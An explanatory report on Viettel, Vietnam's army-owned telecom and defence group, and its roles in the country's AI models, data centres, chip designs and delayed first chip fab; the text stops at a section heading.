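# Viettel's role in Vietnam's AI, data centre and chip fabrication plans

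## What is Viettel, and why is it given national technology projects?

Viettel, formally the Viettel Military Industry and Telecoms Group, is a state company under Vietnam's Ministry of National Defence. It runs the country's largest telecom network, makes missiles, radars and drones for the armed forces, and has mobile operators in Asia, Africa and the Americas. In recent years Vietnam's leaders have also given it national technology projects. In 2023 a ministry picked Viettel to develop a Vietnamese-language AI model and a virtual assistant for civil servants. In January 2026 the group broke ground on what is to be the country's first fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. It is also building large data centres. The fab has yet to make a chip, and projects like these tend to be announced well before their equipment is working.

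### From army electronics to missiles and mobile networks

Viettel began on 1 June 1989 as the Electronics and Communication Equipment Corporation, or Sigelco. In 1995 it became the Military Electronics and Telecommunications Company, the second firm in Vietnam licensed to offer the full range of telecom services. It broke through commercially in 2000 with cheap long-distance calls between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City over internet technology. In 2004 the Ministry of National Defence took direct charge of the company from the army's Signal Corps, and that October Viettel opened its mobile service. It then launched networks in Cambodia and Laos, and later in countries as far away as Mozambique, Haiti and Peru. It took its present name, which includes the word "Industry", in January 2018, half a year after the government recognised it as a defence and security enterprise.

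Viettel is legally a one-member limited liability company whose sole owner is the Vietnamese state. It is also a production unit of the People's Army, and its chairman and chief executive, Tao Duc Thang, is a lieutenant general. The defence ministry has authority over the group. People's Army Newspaper's *Viettel to be built into a symbol* reports that Deputy Defence Minister Pham Hoai Nam set out Viettel's tasks for the coming year at its annual review for 2025. Nam credited the group's results in part to the direction of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that leads the armed forces, and asked Viettel to keep combining economic development with national defence.

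Viettel delivered the Truong Son and Song Hong missile systems to the navy in 2025 and upgraded S-125-VT systems for the air defence force, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Viettel affirms role as breakthrough resource and trusted pillar of nation*. The army's own newspaper is a reasonable source for what the military received, but not a neutral one on how good the weapons are.

Viettel's finances partly explain why the state relies on it. The group reported revenue of VND220.4 trillion ($8.39 billion) for 2025, up 13.8%, and pre-tax profit of VND56.8 trillion ($2.16 billion), up 4.5% (Hai Yen, 2026, *Viettel posts 4.5% profit growth in 2025 as overseas business drives earnings*). *Viettel Group reports nearly USD 9 billion in revenue*, Index.vn's summary of Viettel's later annual disclosure, gives slightly higher figures of VND223.1 trillion in "revenue and income" and a profit of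 VND57.7 trillion before tax and VND44.6 trillion after it. More important for a company about to build a fab, Viettel held VND177.4 trillion in short-term financial investments at the end of 2025, nearly 45% of its total assets.

Viettel's current share of the home market is less clear. Nam called it the country's No. 1 telecom enterprise but gave no percentage, and an estimate of about 41% of the market by revenue dates from 2012. People's Army Newspaper reported that Viettel's 5G network had 30,000 base stations and 12.6 million subscribers in late 2025, and that Vietnam's telecom and IT sector grew only 3–5% that year. Most people already own phones, so traditional services have little room to grow, and Thang has warned that choosing the wrong technology could be costly, as The Investor's *Viettel chairman flags mounting growth, technology pressures after record 2025* reports. Viettel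 therefore has its own commercial reasons to want AI, computing and chip work, apart from any order to do it.

A few Viettel units do that work. Viettel AI, the group's Artificial Intelligence and Data Services Center, makes its language and speech products. Viettel IDC runs data centres. Viettel Semi, the semiconductor centre, designs chips and presents the fab project publicly. At a trade show in Ho Chi Minh City in December 2026, it exhibited four products it had designed, for uses including telecoms, radar and data security, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Từ thiết kế đến chế tạo, Viettel đầu tư dài hạn* (2026).

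### How a party goal becomes a Viettel project

In Vietnam, the Communist Party sets policy direction and the state carries it out. The chip fabrication plant project went through both before Viettel received it.

In December 2024 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, issued Resolution 57 on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. The Vietnamese text, Bộ Chính trị's *Nghị quyết số 57-NQ/TW* (2024), names no companies, but it calls for a few large "strategic" domestic technology firms able to build digital infrastructure and compete abroad, and for a mechanism for the state to place orders with digital technology firms or assign them tasks. The Politburo also instructed the Government's party committee to lead the drafting of an action programme, and put General Secretary To Lam at the head of a new steering committee, which receives a progress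 report every six months.

The Government has since updated its action programme in Resolution 71/NQ-CP, with specific tasks for ministries and local authorities, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. Nhĩ Anh (2025), in *Local chip makers could receive financial support up to over $390 mln*, reports that on 19 February 2025 the National Assembly passed a resolution that includes a subsidy for the country's first small fab. The subsidy covers up to 30% of the investment, capped at VND10 trillion (about $391 million). To qualify, the plant must be operational by the end of 2030, according to Vietnam Economic News' *Vietnam boosts semiconductor industry with major support policy*, which identifies the law as Resolution 193/2025/QH15.

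According to these accounts, the subsidy is open to whichever Vietnamese enterprise the authorities select. ITPC's *High-tech transition plans reach new stage* is more explicit. It describes a subsidy capped at VND12.8 trillion and a plant under the Ministry of Defence, "directing Viettel to implement" it. That wording probably comes from a draft. If so, officials had Viettel in mind as the builder before the legislature voted on the money.

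The subsidy ceiling also affects who could take the job. Thirty per cent of a project's cost reaches the VND10 trillion ceiling at a total cost of about VND33 trillion, and the subsidy doesn't grow beyond that. The investor has to cover the rest from its own funds or elsewhere. At the end of 2025, Viettel held short-term investments worth more than five times VND33 trillion.

Viettel's assignment to build the fab came after the law. In its statement on the groundbreaking, Viettel (2026) called the fab "a mission assigned by the Ministry of National Defense" under a Government resolution, whose number it did not give. Viettel had planned to complete its own proposal for a chip factory in 2025, according to VOV's *Resolution 57 a boost for technology businesses to transform*, so it had a hand in the plan it was later assigned. In December 2025, while official approval was still pending, it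 sent 20 engineers on a course of nearly 300 hours in chip manufacturing and clean-room work, as Vietstock's *Viettel begins training engineers for Việt Nam’s first chip plant* (2025) reports.

At the plant's groundbreaking on 16 January 2026, then Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh told the Ministry of Finance to report on capital allocation, the Hanoi authorities to hand over the land urgently and provide electricity, water and transport, and other ministries to support the Defence Ministry and Viettel (Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, *Viet Nam starts construction of first domestic chip plant*, 2026). The project was at an early stage, since the land still had to be handed over and the Ministry of Finance still had to report on funding. Viettel promised trial production, the fab's first test runs before regular output, by the end of 2027, a date that Hsiao (2026), in *Vietnam's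 first fab reportedly faces doubts over 2027 target*, described as in question.

Viettel was given the language model project through a much shorter process, more than a year before Resolution 57. In August 2023 Nguyen Huy Dung, a deputy minister of information and communications, signed a decision assigning Viettel to research and test a large Vietnamese language model and a virtual assistant for officials. Báo Hải Dương's *Research and test the development of virtual assistants for officials* (2023) says the director of the National Digital Transformation Agency requested the decision; Trong Dat, writing for VietNamNet, says the request came from the head of the National Committee on Digital Transformation, a different body. Neither report mentions a rival bidder or a fee. Viettel's Cyberspace Center was to do the work using the company's own staff and resources, and finish the trial by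 the end of 2023.

The ministry's requirements were fairly demanding for a free trial. The assistant had to work on websites and phones, take spoken commands in Vietnamese and connect to Zalo, the popular Vietnamese messaging app. Staff without technical training had to be able to add their own data. It also needed training-data connections to government portals for administrative documents, public procurement and citizen data, and to a domestic search engine, "with censorship". Viettel paid for the trial, and the ministry offered a route to official Vietnamese text and a first customer in government, both of which a model developer would find hard to buy.

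One case was a trial of a few months that the company paid for, and the other is a five-year construction project with a claim on the state budget. In both, officials could turn to a company that has money and engineers and answers to a ministry. They can assign Viettel a task rather than offer it incentives, as they would a private firm. It is disputed whether this leads to better AI and chips, or to safer control of them.

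### The national goals and the other companies

The Politburo wants Vietnam to be among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030, and to have at least five digital technology firms on a level with those of advanced countries. It also wants Vietnam to gradually master technologies including AI, semiconductors, cloud computing and 5G and 6G networks. The same programme calls for modern weapons and, gradually, digital technology in military command.

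Much of this overlaps with sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control with its own data, staff and infrastructure. People who use the term disagree about how much of this it requires. The Politburo wants growing technological autonomy and sovereignty in cyberspace, but it also wants foreign companies to put data centres in Vietnam and foreign technology to flow in.

The chip targets come from a separate strategy, the Prime Minister's Decision 1018 of September 2024. Vietnam aims to have at least 100 chip design firms, ten packaging and testing plants and one small fab by 2030, according to WTO Center's *Vietnam unveils semiconductor industry development strategy*. Viettel's plant, at the Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park outside central Hanoi, is meant to be that fab. The strategy is accompanied by a training programme, but official accounts differ on its targets. Viettel's statement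 gives a target of 50,000 chip design engineers by 2030, whereas VNA's *Resolution 57* gives 15,000 people for design and 35,000 for manufacturing, packaging and testing.

Viettel also aims to work on nine of the eleven technologies the government classes as strategic, but it is not the only national champion. FPT, a private technology company, started trial operations at a chip testing plant in autumn 2026, according to The Business Times' *Vietnam’s domestic chip push gains ground as Viettel, FPT unveil new capabilities* (2026). VNPT, the state telecom group that competes with Viettel, has committed to mastering Vietnamese-made generative AI for language, images and sound by 2027, according to VOV. CMC, another private firm, is pursuing an AI programme and cloud computing infrastructure.

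### Chips, language models and data centres

The semiconductor strategy has separate targets for design, fabrication and packaging because these are different businesses. Designers decide what a chip must do, work out its circuits on computers and deliver the design as a set of files. A fab builds the circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Its machines lay down a film, print the circuit pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and change the electrical properties of selected areas, then repeat this for each layer. DUV lithography is the printing step done with deep ultraviolet light. The process takes about 1,000 steps over three months, and a minor error can ruin a line, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Semiconductor manufacturing plant and the mission of high-tech autonomy*. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, gives each one electrical contacts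 and a protective case, and tests it.

Engineers label each generation of chip fabrication technology by its process node, such as the 32 nanometres VNA gives for Hoa Lac. A smaller number means denser circuits, though on modern chips it no longer matches the size of any one part.

Viettel divides making a chip into six stages and counts Vietnam as already taking part in five: product definition, system design, detailed design, packaging and testing, and final integration. The missing stage is fabrication. Deputy Science Minister Bui Hoang Phuong said in VietNamNet's *Chip factories expected to help Vietnam master semiconductor technology* that the country has many design firms and many foreign-owned packaging plants but no fab. Until one is operating, commercial chips that Vietnamese engineers design still have to be made abroad.

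AI has a similar split between what a company makes and what it builds on. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Given some words, it calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one, and repeats. Its parameters are the numbers used in that calculation. Training repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next in the text. At the common two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory, and one with 70 billion takes up about 140. Larger models can generally learn more, but size alone is a poor guide to quality, which also depends on the text and the training.

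Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that others can run the models and train them further. A Vietnamese team can train such a model on more text, mostly in Vietnamese, a step called continued pre-training, and then tune it for particular tasks. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the team depends on a foreign developer for the original model.

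Training and running an AI model both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A GPU, a processor first developed for graphics, does thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The largest models do not fit in one GPU's memory, and training them takes many GPUs working together for weeks or months. These GPUs need fast connections, steady power and cooling, which a data centre provides.

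Operators give the size of a data centre in megawatts because electricity and cooling limit how much equipment it can hold, while the equipment changes every few years. A server with eight high-end GPUs of the 2023 generation draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so one megawatt of computing load could run about 100 such servers, or 800 GPUs, with more power needed for cooling. The same megawatt could instead run web hosting and file storage without any GPUs. Viettel broke ground on three very large data centres in 2025, but the number of GPUs they will contain cannot be worked out from the megawatts in such plans, which are the maximum the sites could eventually support.

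## What AI has Viettel built, and what computers does it run on?

Viettel has built AI assistants for judges and civil servants, speech products, and a series of Vietnamese language models with 120 billion parameters. It was already describing the assistants as working applications in March 2026, two months before it announced the first of the large models, so the models' test scores don't measure the software officials had been using until then.

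### Assistants and speech products

Viettel AI's *Viettel Pioneers Sovereign AI With NVIDIA* (2026) lists legal assistants and assistants for public servants among the company's practical applications. The idea of an assistant for officials dates from the 2023 assignment. The announcement gives no user numbers or accuracy figures for either product.

An AI legal assistant usually searches a database of laws and judgments for passages that match the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The search may return an article that lawmakers have since amended, or the model may misstate a correct one. The most useful figure for a judge would therefore be how often the assistant cites the right provision in its current form. The claimed 30% cut in judges' workload doesn't measure this, and without a stated method it is best treated as unverified. Timing similar cases with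 and without the assistant would be good evidence of a cut, but judges' own estimates would be weak evidence.

Viettel has since put a newer legal model, VAI-LEGAL-1.3, on My Agent, its general assistant platform. Users can ask about regulations, analyse documents and generate contracts, reports or slides in the chat window. More than 1,000 people, not necessarily judges, were testing it in September 2026, according to Viettel AI's *Viettel Advances Legal AI Product With a Specialized Model* (2026). Viettel trained the model on laws, administrative documents and public service procedures. It also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes correct ones more likely. Viettel AI called its internal results on a legal benchmark highly positive but gave no score.

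Viettel's speech products turn Vietnamese speech into text and text into speech. NVIDIA, the American company that makes most of the GPUs used for AI, has described how Viettel's Cyberspace Center trained speech recognition on an earlier NVIDIA system, the DGX A100. The machine let the centre train larger models on more speech patterns, and the centre's image and language work ran about 20 to 60% faster. The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Vietnamese is difficult for speech recognition because tone distinguishes one word from another and accents vary widely by region. A buyer would want separate error rates for northern, central and southern speakers, and for noisy phone calls.

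### Four names for a 120-billion-parameter model

Viettel AI announced VT-Super-120B-A12B in May 2026, VAI-LLM in July and VAI-LEGAL-1.3 in September. On 3 December, Viettel AI and NVIDIA published a research report on VAI-1.3, written by 30 people from the two companies. All four models start from Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA.

Viettel AI does not explain in its announcements how the four are related. They are probably successive versions of one project, since they share a base and an aim, and all but the first share a name. VAI-LEGAL-1.3 has the same version number as VAI-1.3 and is presumably its legal edition. Even so, VAI-1.3's scores do not apply to VT-Super or to the legal model that people are testing. When Viettel AI (2026) announced VAI-LLM, it called the results first steps and said many challenges remained before it had practical products.

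The "A12B" in the name means that about 12 billion of the 120 billion parameters are active at a time. Nemotron 3 Super is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, or fragment of text. It therefore needs much less computation per token than an ordinary model of the same size. It needs just as much memory, though, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills about 240 gigabytes, while NVIDIA's H200, the GPU Viettel has the most of, holds 141. Each running copy therefore needs at least two H200s, unless Viettel compresses the parameters.

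### How Viettel and NVIDIA trained VAI-1.3

Đại Phú (2026) reports in *Việt Nam chính thức có một mô hình AI vượt Mỹ* that VAI-1.3 began with about 100 billion tokens of continued pre-training. Vietnamese text made up 60% of it. The other 40% was multilingual text, mathematics, code and reasoning, included to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. New training changes the same parameters that hold those skills, so training only on Vietnamese text could damage the model's mathematical ability. When the data includes mathematics, such damage shows up as errors, which the training then corrects.

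The developers trained the model on a total of more than 80 billion tokens of Vietnamese from newspapers, books, teaching materials, laws, administrative documents and scientific data, including about 60 billion in continued pre-training. The total counts text again each time it was reused in training, so the amount of distinct text may be smaller. The developers also lengthened the training passages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 so that the model could handle long documents.

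Supervised fine-tuning came next, with about 10.7 million examples of requests and good responses. VAI-1.3 was then trained by distillation, as the student of a larger NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teacher has about 550 billion parameters, nearly 4.6 times as many as VAI-1.3. In a common form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than a single correct answer. The student can pick up abilities that its developers would struggle to teach from their own data.

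The Vietnamese material is harder for a foreign developer to match. Viettel AI's *Viettel Trains 120-Billion-Parameter Vietnamese Sovereign AI Model* (2026) lists VT-Super's Vietnamese sources as administrative data, business operating data, real conversations and specialised documents. Much of this is unlikely to be on the open web.

Viettel's training was modest by NVIDIA's standards. NVIDIA distilled its own successor to the base model from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, and that stage alone used 1 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Viettel's continued pre-training (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

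### How VAI-1.3 compares with other models

The developers compared VAI-1.3 with four open-weight models of similar size: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3 Super itself, and SEA-LION-v4.8, a model for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore. VAI-1.3 came first on all six tests that the report highlights. Đại Phú gives these scores for four of them:

| Test | VAI-1.3 | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Super | GPT-OSS |
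|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMLU (knowledge and understanding of Vietnamese) | 85.47 | 84.71 | 76.56 | 74.81 |
| Vi-Safety (safe responses in Vietnamese) | 97.99 | 94.30 | 81.54 | 87.58 |
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 93.33 | 86.67 | 80.00 | 76.67 |
| Tau2-Airline (multi-step tasks with tools) | 78 | 66 | 50 | 46 |

On the other two tests, VAI-1.3 scored 84.43 for MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning across many fields, and 66.85 for LongBench-V2, which covers reading long texts.

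Some of these leads are small. AIME-25 has 30 problems, taken from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, so VAI-1.3's score of 93.33 is 28 right answers and Qwen3.5's 86.67 is 26. A model that solves 90% of such problems on average will vary by between one and two problems from run to run, so a lead of two is weak evidence that VAI-1.3 is better at mathematics. Its lead of five over GPT-OSS is stronger evidence. The problems have also been public since February 2025, so any model trained later may have seen some of them.

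Tau2-Airline tests a model as an airline's customer service agent, which has to look up and change bookings while following the airline's rules. It has 50 tasks, so VAI-1.3 completed 39, Qwen3.5 33 and Nemotron 3 Super 25. VAI-1.3's lead over Qwen3.5 could again be partly luck, but its gain of 14 tasks over Nemotron 3 Super, its base model, is hard to explain by chance. A high score on Vi-Safety means that a model responds as the test's makers think it should, and how much that matters depends on which requests they chose.

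The comparison with Nemotron 3 Super is the most informative because it shows what the extra training added. VAI-1.3 scored about 9 points higher on VMLU and 16 higher on Vi-Safety. In a separate comparison, it also beat Nemotron 3 Super on all six English-language tests, so the extra training does not seem to have caused serious forgetting. The Vietnamese gains are consistent with the Vietnamese training data. Vietnamese newspapers and laws are less likely to explain why VAI-1.3 also solved four more mathematics problems and completed 14 more airline tasks. I would be cautious about crediting those gains to local data, because the training also involved a teacher model with 550 billion parameters.

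SEA-LION-v4.8 is the rival most like VAI-1.3. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes continued pre-training of the same base model, Nemotron 3 Super, with more weight on questions and answers, worked reasoning, code and translated text than on general web pages. Comparing the two therefore means comparing two ways of adapting one American model. VAI-1.3 is ahead, but Đại Phú does not give the margin.

Some rivals beat VAI-1.3 on coding and specialised scientific reasoning. The comparison also omits the strongest models from OpenAI and Alibaba, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, which NVIDIA released in October 2026. GPT-OSS was already 16 months old. VAI-1.3 is a strong Vietnamese model for its size, but the headline of Đại Phú's article overstates this as a victory over America and China.

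### Data centres in use and under construction

Viettel had 14 data centres with a combined capacity of 87 megawatts in April 2024, when it opened the 30-megawatt Hoa Lac centre outside Hanoi, The Investor reported. Viettel has since started two much larger projects.

| Site | Capacity | Racks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoa Lac, Hanoi | 30 MW | 2,400 | Open since April 2024 |
| Tan Phu Trung, Ho Chi Minh City | Up to 140 MW planned | About 10,000 planned | Under construction since April 2025 |
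| An Khanh, Hanoi | Total not given | Not given | Under construction since August 2025 |

Tan Phu Trung would be Vietnam's first data centre above 100 megawatts, according to VietnamPlus (2025). Viettel expected to open the first phase in the first quarter of 2026 and finish the rest within five years, according to w.media's *Viettel breaks ground on large scale data centre*. In August 2026, the industry directory Data Center Map still listed the site as under construction on its page *Viettel Tan Phu Trung DC*. The first phase had probably not opened on schedule, though directories can be out of date.

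An Khanh is a VND17.5 trillion ($665 million) project on 1.9 hectares, according to the directory Baxtel. Its high-performance rooms allow up to 60 kilowatts per rack, according to Data Center Map, which could power several servers with eight high-end GPUs each. Hoa Lac's 30 megawatts average 12.5 kilowatts per rack, roughly enough for one such server.

Viettel's working capacity seems to have changed little since 2024. Viet Nam News' *Viettel launches APAC’s first Tier III-certified AI data centre*, about a certification at Hoa Lac in mid-2026, lists 14 data centres, 11,500 racks and 81,000 square metres for Viettel Cloud, the same totals as in April 2024. Either Viettel opened nothing large in between or the newspaper repeated old figures. Viettel aims to have 24 data centres and 560 megawatts by 2030, according to Blackridge Research's *Viettel Allocates $1 Billion for Data Center and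 R&D Center Projects*. A complete Tan Phu Trung would supply less than a third of the increase from 87 megawatts to 560.

### About a thousand GPUs

The mid-2026 certification was for Hoa Lac 2, which is probably the centre that opened in 2024, since both have the same number of racks. The Uptime Institute, an American body that certifies data centres, rated it Tier III, which means staff can maintain its power and cooling equipment without shutting down the computers. Viettel used its own H200 servers as the load for the test, whereas most operators use equipment that simulates one.

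Viettel has not given a GPU count for the H200 cluster in these announcements, but the cluster's entry in TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, allows a good estimate. The entry lists 123,264 "cores", counting both the cores of the ordinary processors and the computing units of the GPUs. A typical server of this type has two 48-core processors and eight H200s with 132 units each, for a total of 1,152. Dividing 123,264 by 1,152 gives exactly 107 servers, or 856 GPUs. Viet Nam News also reports more than 100 servers, although it calls them "server clusters".

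The H200 cluster ranked 60th in the world in June 2026, with a measured speed of 40.21 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). TOP500's *FPT AI Factory Vietnam* ranks the private firm FPT's Hanoi cluster 53rd, at 46.65 petaflops, and the same arithmetic gives it 1,016 GPUs of the slightly older H100 type. FPT's cluster had entered the list a year earlier, in 38th place. Viettel is thus one of at least two large owners of AI computing in Vietnam, and the smaller of the two on this list.

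Viettel AI also runs a cluster of 22 NVIDIA DGX B200 systems, which started work on 6 February 2026, according to Viettel AI's *Viettel operates Vietnam's first latest-generation NVIDIA supercomputer*. Each system has eight GPUs of a newer generation than the H200, for a total of 176. Viettel rates the cluster at 1.5 exaflops, or 1,500 petaflops. This isn't comparable with the H200 cluster's 40 petaflops, because TOP500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, the precise kind that scientific simulations need. Viettel's figure almost certainly refers to the less precise arithmetic that AI can tolerate, since NVIDIA rates a DGX B200 at 72 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which comes to about 1,600 for 22 systems.

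This is enough for the kind of training Viettel does. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, so VAI-1.3's continued pre-training would take 6 × 12 billion × 100 billion, or 7.2 × 10²¹ calculations. Large training runs operate well below a machine's rated speed, but even at a tenth of that speed, the DGX cluster could finish in about 13 hours. Trial runs, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would add a good deal more time. Training a competitive model from scratch takes trillions of tokens, which would take the same cluster months.

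The two clusters together have about 1,030 GPUs and draw perhaps 1.4 megawatts before cooling, around a twentieth of Hoa Lac's capacity. Most of the space in Viettel's data centres is therefore available for ordinary hosting, storage and telecom work, or for future GPUs. VOV's *Tích hợp "siêu chip" H200* (2026) reports that Viettel Cloud has offered H200 computing to businesses since July 2026.

### Which parts are Vietnamese?

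Viettel supplies the Vietnamese text, much of the tuning and the buildings. NVIDIA supplies the base model, the teacher model and the GPUs. Its engineers also worked on the training and held workshops for Viettel's staff. Viettel can run its models on its own machines inside Vietnam, so a court's questions need not be sent to a foreign company's servers, though this leaves open whether an army-owned company should hold them.

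Viet Nam News describes Viettel Cloud as wholly developed by the company. Viettel is also a top-tier member of the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source cloud software, according to the foundation's *Viettel Takes Center Stage as the First Vietnamese Platinum Member*. But Viettel IDC also sells a "sovereign" cloud that runs on VMware, a product of the American company Broadcom. Viettel IDC is the only Southeast Asian firm among the 57 sovereign cloud providers on Broadcom's list, according to Tuấn Sơn's *Viettel IDC* (2026).

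Viettel's copy of Nemotron 3 Super would keep working if its partnership with NVIDIA ended, because NVIDIA has published the model's parameters and Viettel holds them itself. Keeping up with new versions is harder, because Viettel has to repeat its training on the new base. It can reuse its data and methods, but the changes it made to the old model's parameters do not carry over. Viettel said in March 2026 that it would adopt new versions of Nemotron as they came out, and NVIDIA released one in October, before the VAI-1.3 report appeared. If NVIDIA stopped publishing such models, Viettel could turn to another open-weight developer, such as Alibaba.

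Viettel has no comparable alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs. Its software and its engineers' experience are built around them, and it will need many more to fill An Khanh and Tan Phu Trung with AI servers. Those purchases depend on NVIDIA's supply and on US export controls.

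## Can Viettel design and manufacture chips?

Viettel can design useful chips, but it cannot yet manufacture any. Outside factories make its chips, and the site of its own fab still had no buildings in October 2026, nine months after the groundbreaking.

### What Viettel's chips do

Viettel launched its semiconductor strategy in 2017, according to Vietstock, and set up its current chip unit in March 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Viettel Semi exhibited four products in December 2026, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ: two chips for 5G base stations, a radar module and a security chip called VGC v1.0.

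The two 5G chips go into a base station's radio unit, which sits near the antenna. One chip, the digital front end, moves the outgoing signal to the right channel, trims the peaks that would overload the amplifier and controls the rest of the unit. The other, the radio chip, converts between this signal and radio waves. According to People's Army Newspaper's *Viettel announces successful development of 5G chips and AI assistant*, the digital front end is about as complex as Apple's A7, the 2013 iPhone processor, and does a trillion calculations per second.

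Viettel (2023) exaggerated when it announced the digital front end and said it had taken full control of its 5G infrastructure. Its engineers had used design tools from the American company Synopsys, and a 5G station that Viettel installed in central Hanoi that year ran on chips from Qualcomm, another American company (People's Army Newspaper, *Viettel announces first 5G station using Qualcomm's ASICs*). Viettel has not said how many of its roughly 30,000 5G stations contain its own chips.

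The radar module works in the X band, at 8 to 11 gigahertz. It combines an amplifier for outgoing pulses, a second amplifier for faint echoes and a switch between the two. Modern military radars use hundreds or thousands of such modules and steer the beam by adjusting the timing of each one instead of turning the antenna. Viettel makes radars for the armed forces, so it is an obvious customer for its own module. It also offers the design to other radar makers, according to a promotional post by myth2 on the chip forum SemiWiki. The post gives a Viettel email address for technical questions and lists two versions, with outputs of 37 and 40 dBm, or about 5 and 10 watts.

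VGC v1.0 is a chip that encrypts data. Viettel developed it with the Government Cipher Committee, the state's cryptography agency, after the defence ministry assigned the task, according to Báo Đầu tư's *Khi Viettel xây bệ phóng cho con chip make in Vietnam* (2026). The committee's M2 factory set the security requirements and integrated the encryption algorithm, and Viettel Semi designed the chip. The algorithm, MKV, is a Vietnamese national standard, and the chip has a dedicated circuit for it. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam’s first homegrown security chip unveiled* (2026) reports that the chip encrypts and decrypts about 15 times faster than software alone. The developers also wanted to avoid imported security chips, which might leak data.

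More than 40 engineers and other specialists spent 24 months on the chip, according to Linh Linh's *Phía sau con chip bảo mật đầu tiên do Việt Nam* (2026). The first batch passed its tests in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the team finished a prototype secure USB drive. The chip is to be used first in such drives for Party, state and defence bodies, according to VnExpress' *Chip bảo mật 28 nm do kỹ sư Việt phát triển* (2026). The chip's certificate covers economic and social uses, so drives that hold state secrets may need further approval.

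Later security chips should take less work because Viettel can reuse the processor, encryption and secure start-up blocks from VGC v1.0, which uses RISC-V, a free and open standard for processor instructions. Báo Đầu tư cites an estimate by Don Bouldin of the University of Tennessee that making a component reusable adds about 50% to the original effort and saves about 70% on the next design. Two designs would then take 1.8 times the effort of one ordinary design instead of twice the effort, and the saving would grow with each further design.

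### Who manufactures them?

According to myth2, Viettel Semi is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, has made a version of Viettel's 5G receiver circuit on a 28-nanometre process, according to the forum post. The catalogue also includes a signal converter designed for a 28-nanometre process at UMC, another Taiwanese firm. One of the two companies probably makes the finished 5G chips, but there is no confirmation in the post.

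VGC v1.0 is also a 28-nanometre chip, made by a manufacturer that Viettel and the committee have not named. Before sending out the design, the team encrypted its netlist, the file that lists a circuit's components and connections. Linh Linh notes that this protects some sensitive information but does not remove every hardware risk. A factory needs a circuit's physical layout to print it, so a determined manufacturer could still study the chip, which is the best security argument for a domestic fab.

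Viettel has not published production volumes for any of the four products. The security chip has progressed to a tested first batch and a prototype drive, but this does not show that it is in large-scale use.

### The fab, from approval to an empty site

The National Assembly agreed the subsidy in February 2025, and SEMI dates the approval of the fab to March. Reports from that time, including eeNews Europe's *Vietnam approves US$500 million plan for country's first wafer fab*, put the plan at about $500 million. This was probably the state's contribution and not the full cost, because ITPC says the budget would cover 30% of the investment, up to $512 million. By December, the Government had assigned the project to the defence ministry and Viettel.

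On 16 January 2026, Viettel began building a chip plant on a 27-hectare site in the Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park. Hai Yen's *Viettel commences work on Vietnam's first chip fab* (2026), published that day, reported that the plant would start at 32 nanometres. Viettel promised to finish construction, receive the technology from a supplier and begin trial production by the end of 2027. It would then spend 2028 to 2030 tuning its processes and upgrading its equipment, according to Reuters' *Viettel begins construction of Vietnam's first chip plant* (2026).

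On 26 October 2026, a Reuters investigation found that Viettel was unlikely to meet the 2027 target for its chip plant (AsiaOne, *Vietnam's first chip plant unlikely to meet 2027 target*, 2026). Reporters who visited the site the week before found it covered in wild vegetation. Satellite images from January and October showed no buildings, only a white concrete slab among the plants.

A person with direct knowledge of the project blamed both Viettel's inexperience in building chip factories and administrative obstacles to getting government money quickly. Three other people said Viettel had been negotiating for months with ASML, the Dutch market leader in lithography machines, without reaching a deal. Two of them said the talks covered a DUV machine. ASML declined to comment, and Vietnam's finance ministry did not respond.

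Viettel replied that the project was "progressing in line with the established plan and schedule" and that it was carrying out the work in phases. The reply, as Reuters quoted it, does not mention 2027.

The evidence about the site is strong because the images and the visit agree, and anyone can check them. The explanation for the delay comes from one anonymous person, but it fits the fact that the prime minister was still asking the finance ministry to report on capital in January. The authorities put the plant's cost at about $1.3 billion, which Viettel could cover from its short-term investments. The obstacle is therefore more likely to be the state's share of the money, or permission to spend it.

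Viettel and official media have since repeated the plan. On 3 November, The Business Times reported targets of trial production in 2027 and full operation by 2030. A month later, Viettel Semi presented its investments in packaging, testing and the fab at the SEMIEXPO trade show, and Báo Điện tử Chính phủ described the Hoa Lac project as under way. Neither report mentions a deal with ASML.

Trial production by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely. TSMC took about 22 months to build and open its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, and another ten to reach volume production. If Viettel had started on its buildings in November 2026 and matched TSMC's pace, its plant would open in about September 2028. A small pilot line could be quicker to build, but Viettel has never built one.

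The time set aside for tuning the process is also short. Each wafer takes about three months to make, so a team that waited for the finished wafer before correcting the process would get only about 12 attempts in three years. Engineers can save time by testing short sequences of steps, but some faults appear only in a complete chip.

### A small budget and no named partner

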